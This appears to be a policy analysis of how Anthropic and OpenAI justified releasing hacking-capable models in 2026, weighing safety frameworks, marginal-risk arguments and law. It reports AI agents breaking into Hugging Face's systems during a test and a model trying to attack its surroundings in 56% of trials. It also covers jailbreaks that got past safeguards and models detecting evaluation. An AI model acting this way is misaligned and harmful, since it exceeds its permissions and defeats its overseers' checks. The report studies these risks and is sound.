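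The policy also has no threshold for hacking ability. Its four thresholds cover help with making known chemical and biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic used to keep cyber operations under "active assessment", and dropped them without explanation in the February 2026 rewrite. They suggest the company may have come to think such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic can still examine hacking if it chooses, and it restricted Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking skills. But it has not promised to weigh a model's hacking skills against its benefits.

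Outsiders check the reasoning only in some cases. Anthropic must get an external review if a report on a model past the research-automation threshold leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and may dispute any of the main claims, but they don't have to judge whether the benefits are large enough. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic is still mostly "grading its own homework".

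In one such review, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public data when it examined the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed in July.

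### The marginal risk argument

Anthropic has gradually given more weight to the argument that a release adds little risk if other companies' models already pose the same danger. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advances.

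Version 3.4 imposes extra duties on Anthropic if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on the marginal risk argument to go ahead. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, and set out the benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones.

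Those benefits may include "considerations related to our mission" and Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic could cite these benefits for almost any successful model. For example, a model that writes advertising copy brings in money and helps keep Anthropic among the leading developers, which helps pay for its safety research and gives it influence with governments. If these benefits are enough, the clause gives little guidance on which models the company should release.

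The policy does limit the argument in two useful ways. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is relatively small. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is also based on how much a model helps compared with a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed date, a danger does not drop out of the assessment just because every developer has caught up.

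The main weakness is that the extra duties apply only once Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk is high. If it rates the risk as low, it can skip the comparison with rivals, the account of its lobbying and the board's approval. METR's review suggests that informed people can disagree about such ratings. Anthropic said it dropped its earlier rules partly because they gave it a similar incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

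Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to think better of it. Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research, or by using the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its effect on the total risk. They prefer that it admit what it is unlikely to do. But they also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which would not react the same way if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and justified the release anyway. They suggest that the company could at least require its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, which would have been closer to a justification for each release.

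Anthropic's rules can also become stricter depending on its competitors' models and protections. The rules call a model "highly capable" if it crosses the research-automation threshold. If Anthropic has or will imminently develop such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make the same kind of argument, Anthropic must at least match their overall level of protection for its own highly capable models, and delay until it does.

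It is unclear whether these duties now apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the research-automation threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". In a document dated the day before, Anthropic said it believed that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since the first is about the company's progress and the second is about a single model. The duty to delay when no rival is close also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will imminently develop, so a forecast could be enough to trigger it. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether such a model was imminent, and the duty would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no rival would soon have one.

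### The benefits Anthropic counts

In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic described what it can do because it is one of the leading developers. It promotes especially useful applications, for example by giving nonprofits discounts of 70–75% and connecting its models to scientific literature through tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It develops safety practices, such as classifiers that are hard to trick, and makes them cheap enough for other companies to copy. It also publishes what it learns about its models' dangerous abilities and advises governments.

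Anthropic gave two reasons why this work depends on its position. First, a safety practice becomes less burdensome when a company has to use it while competing for customers, and a research group outside the industry could only theorise about that. Second, policymakers take Anthropic's advice more seriously because it has built some of the most capable models. Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that its "continued AI development and deployment to date" passed a societal cost-benefit test, because this activity kept it in a position to do such good. This conclusion covered the company as a whole, and the report does not say which models were worth releasing.

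Anthropic added that the section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. By August, it had raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The August report has a section, numbered 5.3, on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises its list:

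- limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners and delaying its wider release;
- refusing to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons;
- supporting state safety laws and proposing a framework for regulation;
- building strong safeguards, and studying its models' character, alignment and welfare;
- publishing information about risks and accepting independent scrutiny;
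- responding to the disruption of jobs, and supporting especially beneficial uses.

Anthropic again concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test.

Some of these benefits depend on particular releases much more than others. Anthropic could have supported a safety law without selling Fable 5. Its safeguards research depends more on releases, because people who try to get past a public model's safeguards find weaknesses that a laboratory might miss. To use this as an argument for a specific release, Anthropic would have to show that it could not have learned the same things from a less dangerous model.

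Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview is an odd thing to count as a benefit, because Anthropic built the model and holding it back mainly prevented harm that the company would otherwise have caused. The restraint is a benefit only compared with a world in which a less careful developer reached the same capability first and sold it to everyone. That comparison may be realistic, but supporting it would take evidence about what rivals were building and how they would have released it.

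A company that adds up its benefits across the whole business should do the same with its harms. The August report has a section on how Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz's summary, other developers train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Anthropic's models in their own AI research, learn from its ideas, and attract more investment because it has shown what is possible and profitable. In February, Anthropic called this acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its conclusion. If the acceleration is as large as Mowshowitz thinks, it could outweigh many of the benefits on the list. Nobody has a good way to measure it.

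Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also combines the benefits of many products. It mentions more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity software flaws that defenders found with Claude, the company's family of models, along with help for teams fighting Ebola and a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. These may all be real benefits, and people might reasonably add them up when deciding whether to fund or work for Anthropic. But to decide whether to release a particular model, they would need to know which of the benefits required that model.

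### The whole business or each model?

The case for judging the whole business begins with what Anthropic calls a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. This applies the marginal risk argument to a company instead of a model.

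Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the strategy in October 2026 after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways the company seemed to be falling short. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development is possible, and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. He named decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including strict biological safeguards and its early backing of SB 53, a California safety law.

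Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and protect their models. That is a good reason to want careful developers, and also to examine releases individually, since most of the choices he mentions are about particular models.

Some risks come from the company more than from any product. The August report disclosed that a mistaken "internal use" label had left exchanges with contractors without Anthropic's biological classifiers for eleven months. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to Mowshowitz. Assessors reviewing each model separately could have missed it, because they might have assumed the classifiers were on. So a company-wide review is worth having even if every release also needs its own justification.

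Defenders of the company-wide approach could also argue that judging models separately would give the wrong answer. Suppose Anthropic needs about ten strong releases over several years to stay at the frontier. It could skip any one of them without losing its position, so a strict reviewer might give each release no credit for the safety work that the position makes possible. If the reviewer then blocked all ten, Anthropic would lose its position and could no longer do that safety work.

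This is a real problem, but a reviewer could solve it without approving everything, by asking how much each release changes Anthropic's chance of staying at the frontier and giving the release credit for that change. If staying at the frontier were worth 100 units and a release raised the chance of it by five percentage points, the release would get 5 units of credit. It would still fail if it added 20 units of harm and only 10 of other benefits. The reviewer would also have to consider restricted release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and remained one of the leading developers, which suggests it does not need a general release of every capability to keep its position.

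Critics doubt that Anthropic can judge this fairly. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the benefits and praises the August report for disclosing embarrassing mistakes, but says of the conclusion, "they would think that". Calvin's list included the company's huge purchases of computing power, its spending on faster AI research and its abandoned promise to pause. Amodei replied that the purchases and research spending were ordinary business, that the policy changes gave necessary flexibility, and that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

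These criticisms show why the bet is a poor test of whether a particular release is justified, though they don't show that the bet is wrong. A hospital that saves thousands of lives a year still has to justify a dangerous operation on a particular patient, and its surgeons' confidence in the hospital is not a reason to operate.

### The complaint about Mythos Preview

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking version 3.0 of its policy when the policy was just weeks old. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis. Anthropic published this discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it announced that about 40 more organisations would have access, but its launch partners had already been using the model for weeks.

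The critics argued that if giving the model to 40 selected organisations was a public deployment, giving it to the launch partners must have been one too. The partners also made software that much of the internet relied on, so a model that misbehaved on their systems could have done unusually widespread damage.

One reply was that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, so Anthropic had published its analysis before it had to. Wording that implied otherwise might have been left over from an earlier plan for a general release. The critics answered that Anthropic had itself cited the rule when explaining why it was publishing, and that a company should not benefit from ambiguity in its own promises.

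They were less sure about a second possible breach. Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, and its policy required a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company rated the model's overall risk of misalignment as very low but higher than before, which might or might not count as "significant". The policy set no deadline for this determination, so Anthropic could delay the discussion by delaying the determination.

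Version 3.4 still does not define public deployment, and the 30-day period still starts from Anthropic's own determination. The missing definition matters more as restricted releases become more common, because a model can reach thousands of professionals without being public in the ordinary sense.

### OpenAI's limit on severe harm

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model might find and exploit zero-day flaws in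 many hardened, critical systems without human help.

OpenAI may release a model it rates High only if the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026, which fits that rule.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The group considers the model's capabilities, how it could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and the existing danger from other companies' models. The model's benefits are not among these factors, so OpenAI could not formally excuse weak safeguards on Astra by pointing to the flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found. Benefits could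 still influence the decision informally, because people have to judge what counts as sufficient.

Benefits can also affect who gets access. OpenAI can rely on identity checks as one of its safeguards, so it can give vetted defenders a model that refuses fewer requests without lowering its standard for severe harm. This is a better way to account for defenders' needs than letting the benefits to them offset the risk of a general release.

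One drawback of this kind of limit is that OpenAI does not have to show that a model under the limit will benefit anyone, whereas someone introducing a new source of radiation would have to show a benefit. The limit could also block a model whose benefits were larger than its risks, although many people would accept that when the possible harms are this large.

The clause on competitors allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

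These conditions are stricter than an ordinary marginal risk argument, but they don't prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could argue for lowering its own to 70%, since attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If another company then released a model that blocked 30%, OpenAI could make the same argument for 40%. Its safeguards would become much weaker while remaining better than the worst available. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons partly addresses this problem by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. But this fixed baseline determines only which models need safeguards, not how strong the safeguards must be.

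### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, which include levels for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, so it justifies an individual release mainly in terms of risk. When the company introduced the framework in 2024, it wrote that safeguards can slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available, and that it wanted to strike a balance. It has also warned that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

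The framework Meta published in February 2025 builds a form of the marginal risk argument into its definitions. Its risk thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, such as a devastating cyberattack. Meta would stop developing a model that did so and could not be made safer, and would withhold one that brought attackers significantly closer to that outcome. But if attackers could do the same thing with existing tools, the model might never reach the threshold. The test therefore becomes easier to pass as other companies release dangerous models. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, which Meta has often released, because nobody can withdraw them and the next developer can cite them.

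### What the law requires

Governments have used the companies' frameworks as a starting point for regulation. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the models, protect them against theft, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show compliance by other means.

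The Code comes closer than any of the companies' frameworks to requiring a justification of each release. Before putting a model on the EU market, a company that has signed the Code normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the company has allowed. The company must consider hacking among those risks, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. One report can cover several models when their assessments can't be understood separately.

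This is still a test of risk, so the company does not have to show that people will gain more from the new model than from those they already have. The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge them. A general model with modest benefits and acceptable risks could pass, and so could a defensive tool, but neither would support the case for releasing the other.

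California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law counts certain kinds of incident as catastrophic if a single one causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When developers release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk for releasing a model or require companies to compare its risks with its benefits.

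SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin complained that the compliance framework was weaker and contained nothing binding about internal use of models, while Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's promise to weigh risks against benefits is in the voluntary policy, so California may have no power to enforce it.

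## What reasons did Anthropic and OpenAI give for their cyber releases in 2026?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework required it to explain a model's benefits on the day of release, so the reasons appear mostly in announcements. Both companies justified restricted releases by how the models could help defenders, and general releases mainly by the strength of the safeguards. Neither argued openly that its work with defenders made up for the risk of a general release. Anthropic came closest in August, when it said that its programme for defenders had gained time before similar models spread.

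To argue that a product will do more good than harm, a company has to say what good it will do as well as how its safeguards will limit the harm.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Customers in general, with extra access for vetted defenders | Net benefit |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Selected organisations | Head start and net benefit |
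| 9 June | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Customers in general | Net benefit, mostly the safeguards half |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Selected organisations | Net benefit |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | Approved security professionals | Head start and net benefit |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Customers in general; vetted users | Same as in June |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Customers in general, with advanced security work limited to a few testers | Safeguards |
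| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Some approved security customers | Net benefit |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Customers in general; vetted users | Same as in June |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in widely used software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's main safeguard was choosing who could use the model. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5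 for Select Partners*.

Anthropic gave the head-start argument. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed to act first. The restricted release by itself also has a good net-benefit argument. The partners owned or maintained the software, so they could fix much of what the model found, and Anthropic knew who they were.

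Anthropic added that the new hacking abilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Keeping that lead is a reason to build powerful models, but it has little bearing on who should be able to use them.

Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it wanted all its customers to be able to use equally capable models eventually, once it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It did not make release conditional on repairs, such as patches for most of the critical flaws the model had found, though one might expect such a target if the head start was meant to make a later release safer. Anthropic did promise to report within 90 days on what the partners had fixed and learned. That deadline fell in early July, four weeks after the general release of Fable 5.

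### How one model became two products

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

The products handle customers' requests differently. Classifiers check whether each question sent to Fable 5 concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers. If it does, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the customer gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 could not reason well enough to complete the riskiest requests. Anthropic said that Opus took over in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

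Anthropic switched off the hacking classifiers for the Glasswing partners. It also planned to let a few biologists use the model with the biology classifiers off and the hacking classifiers on. The names Fable and Mythos therefore refer to different permissions for the same system.

This arrangement undermines any claim that defenders could get their tool only if Anthropic also released the general one. Defenders had already used Mythos Preview for weeks without a general release. Sales of Fable 5 might help pay for work with defenders, but Anthropic did not make that argument at the launch.

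Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by saying that the model's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests.

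These results are good evidence that the safeguards would stop a casual criminal, but a well-funded team could spend much longer trying to bypass them. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' data from these models for 30 days.

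### Did Anthropic cite the defenders' programme for Fable 5?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said such models could "do profound good for the world", and gave Project Glasswing as an early example and life sciences research as another. But Anthropic had set up Fable 5 to pass security requests, and most biology requests, to Opus 4.8. At the launch, the examples were therefore evidence of what Mythos 5 could do for vetted users, but only weak evidence for putting Fable 5 on general sale.

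The announcement covered both products, so it was reasonable to mention the benefits of both. Anthropic also gave examples that applied to Fable 5. The payments company Stripe had used it to update a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. That is a commercial benefit, unrelated to helping defenders.

Anthropic also mentioned Glasswing as an earlier stage in its plan, when it had limited the first model to defenders while it developed safeguards. By the launch of Fable 5, it thought the safeguards were ready. It did not say at the launch that the partners' repairs had made Fable 5 safer to release.

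Ten weeks later, Anthropic came closer to saying so in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It wrote that Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals, and it called Fable 5 "the first step" in widening access. Anthropic was making the head-start argument, but it did not say how many of the dangerous flaws defenders had fixed by 9 June, or how many would have been enough.

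The head start and the safeguards can support each other. Earlier repairs can reduce Fable 5's risk only if some attacks get past its classifiers. Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so repairs could limit the damage when they did. This is probably the strongest argument for counting Glasswing in favour of Fable 5. Supporting it would require estimates of how often attackers would get past the classifiers and how many of the flaws they then found would already have been fixed on people's machines.

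### The US government's restrictions in June

Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software flaws and written code that showed how to exploit one of them.

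Anthropic replied with the marginal risk argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed", and did not mention Project Glasswing. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

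These tests support a marginal risk argument better than a general remark about competitors does, because they compare particular outputs from named models. They suggest that the Amazon technique gave attackers very little, but they cannot show that the next jailbreak will be as harmless. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities. A jailbreak that unlocked most of them would greatly increase what attackers could do, and Anthropic thought it likely that somebody would eventually find one.

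Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

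It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what someone can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The comparison with existing tools would help companies focus on the jailbreaks that matter. But it would also make the same jailbreak look less serious each time a rival released a more capable model, which is the usual weakness of the marginal risk argument.

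On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for a small group of known users. That order makes sense if the danger depends more on who has a model than on what the model can do. The episode also hurt defence, since vetted security teams lost Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a problem with Fable 5's safeguards.

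### The 5.1 and 5.2 models

In August Anthropic gave more defenders the benefit of Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Claude Security, a product for business customers, began using the model to scan their code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic said it was arranging for other security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

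Anthropic's reason was that direct access poses the greatest danger, because it lets a criminal try to steer the model. This argument is sensible, and it weakens the defensive case for a general release, because ordinary businesses can get the results of a scan without access to the model's full abilities.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 again went on general sale with extra safeguards. Vetted scientists could use Mythos 5.1 with fewer biological safeguards, and Anthropic said it would soon offer reduced cyber safeguards through its verification programme. On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised that programme into three levels of access and let security teams apply for Mythos 5.1.

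Fable 5.1 had a defensive benefit of its own because Anthropic let every customer use it to find flaws in source code. A small company that would never apply for special access could check its own software with one of the best models available. Customers could already do this with Opus 5, so the additional benefit was only Fable 5.1's improvement over it. Criminals could use the same function to search public code for flaws, although the safeguards were supposed to stop them from turning a flaw into an attack.

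Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, and said it had found no jailbreak of the most severe kind. It also had commercial reasons for the release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of reusing information the model had already processed, which would make long tasks cheaper.

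Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Anthropic developed the Fable models to release abilities like those of Mythos Preview more widely, with safeguards that limit them in risky areas. *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that without these safeguards, people could use the model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. The main benefits it lists are in programming, research and finance.

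The reasoning had hardly changed since June, but the safeguards now had to restrict a more capable model. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one test of hacking skill, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Safeguards that were good enough for Fable 5 might not be good enough for Fable 5.2, so each release needed new evidence that its safeguards were adequate.

From June onwards, Anthropic launched each Fable model together with its Mythos counterpart, so defenders did not get the later models early either. They had received Mythos Preview in April, at least nine weeks before Fable 5, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was at most somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview on most tasks. That head start may still have reduced the risk from later models, since a repaired flaw usually stays repaired, but it could not have covered flaws that only the newer models could find.

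### OpenAI's first steps

OpenAI began its 2026 cyber releases in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having High hacking ability. That month it also launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave vetted defenders access to more of its models' security skills.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning two months earlier in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It reported that its models' scores in hacking contests had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. It expected this to continue, and planned as if every new model might reach the High level. It wanted to give significant advantages to defenders, who are "often outnumbered and under-resourced", while limiting how much the models helped criminals.

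This was a net-benefit argument that relied on several safeguards, because OpenAI thought that neither restricting the models' knowledge nor vetting their users would be enough alone. The models would refuse clearly abusive requests, automatic systems would monitor for misuse, and vetted users would get access in tiers. OpenAI admitted that it had not yet decided which abilities to give everyone and which to reserve for vetted users.

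OpenAI then released models specifically for security work, one in April and another, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June (The Hacker News, 2026). Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too many legitimate requests.

### The Astra delay and GPT-5.6-Cyber

That summer, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6-Cyber was involved. The incident showed that a model could do damage without any criminal asking it to, which vetting customers would not prevent.

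On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It said it was disclosing this for transparency, and described stricter internal controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It also wrote that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders fix flaws before attackers found them. This is a head-start argument for giving defenders such models.

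Three days later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers the company's general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers specially trained models for riskier work, including testing whether an attack would succeed. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and makes them sign legal statements about their work. From September it also required individual users to log in with a physical security key.

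OpenAI gave two reasons for the release. The first was the head-start argument, that attackers would soon use AI on a large scale, so defenders had only a short time to prepare. The second was the net-benefit argument, that defenders' need for the model outweighed the extra risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had been struggling with frequent refusals from the leading models.

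OpenAI measured the change with an internal test made up of requests for advanced hacking help:

| Model | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference on this test, because OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse. The company had to train another version that would do the work. Anthropic mostly used classifiers to separate Fable from Mythos, so it could offer both without changing the model.

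The completion rates show that GPT-5.6-Cyber was much more willing to help, but not that it was much more capable. It was better than Sol at some specialised tasks, but worse at a test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. Under the standard step limit, Sol also did best on OpenAI's hardest test of writing exploits. Training to refuse was therefore a large part of the difference between the general model and the restricted one, and jailbreaking Sol might give a criminal many of the same skills.

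A 95% completion rate would spare an honest security tester many pointless refusals, but it would help a thief who had stolen the tester's account just as much. The net-benefit argument for GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore depends heavily on the vetting, the security keys and the monitoring.

### The decision to release Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It made Astra generally available two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and more defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue.

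In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI called helping defenders to find and fix flaws "a central pillar of our safety approach". In context, the phrase explains who would get more access, although read alone it could suggest that OpenAI was releasing Astra partly because of its work with defenders. OpenAI then warned that Astra's safeguards would at first hinder legitimate users more than it wanted, and described how it would give defenders access to the advanced functions.

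OpenAI formally based its release decision on its protections. After spending several weeks strengthening and testing them, it concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is the standard in its Preparedness Framework, which does not count benefits to defenders.

OpenAI presented evidence on the risk of criminals using Astra and the risk of Astra acting without permission. In tests with requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. These include classifiers that screen requests, stricter limits for accounts OpenAI considers risky, and monitors that can stop a task.

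To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also thought the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the original incident.

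OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives reasons for caution about results like these. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse than Astra. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program not used in Astra's training. Astra still refused most of them. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. It also cautioned that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

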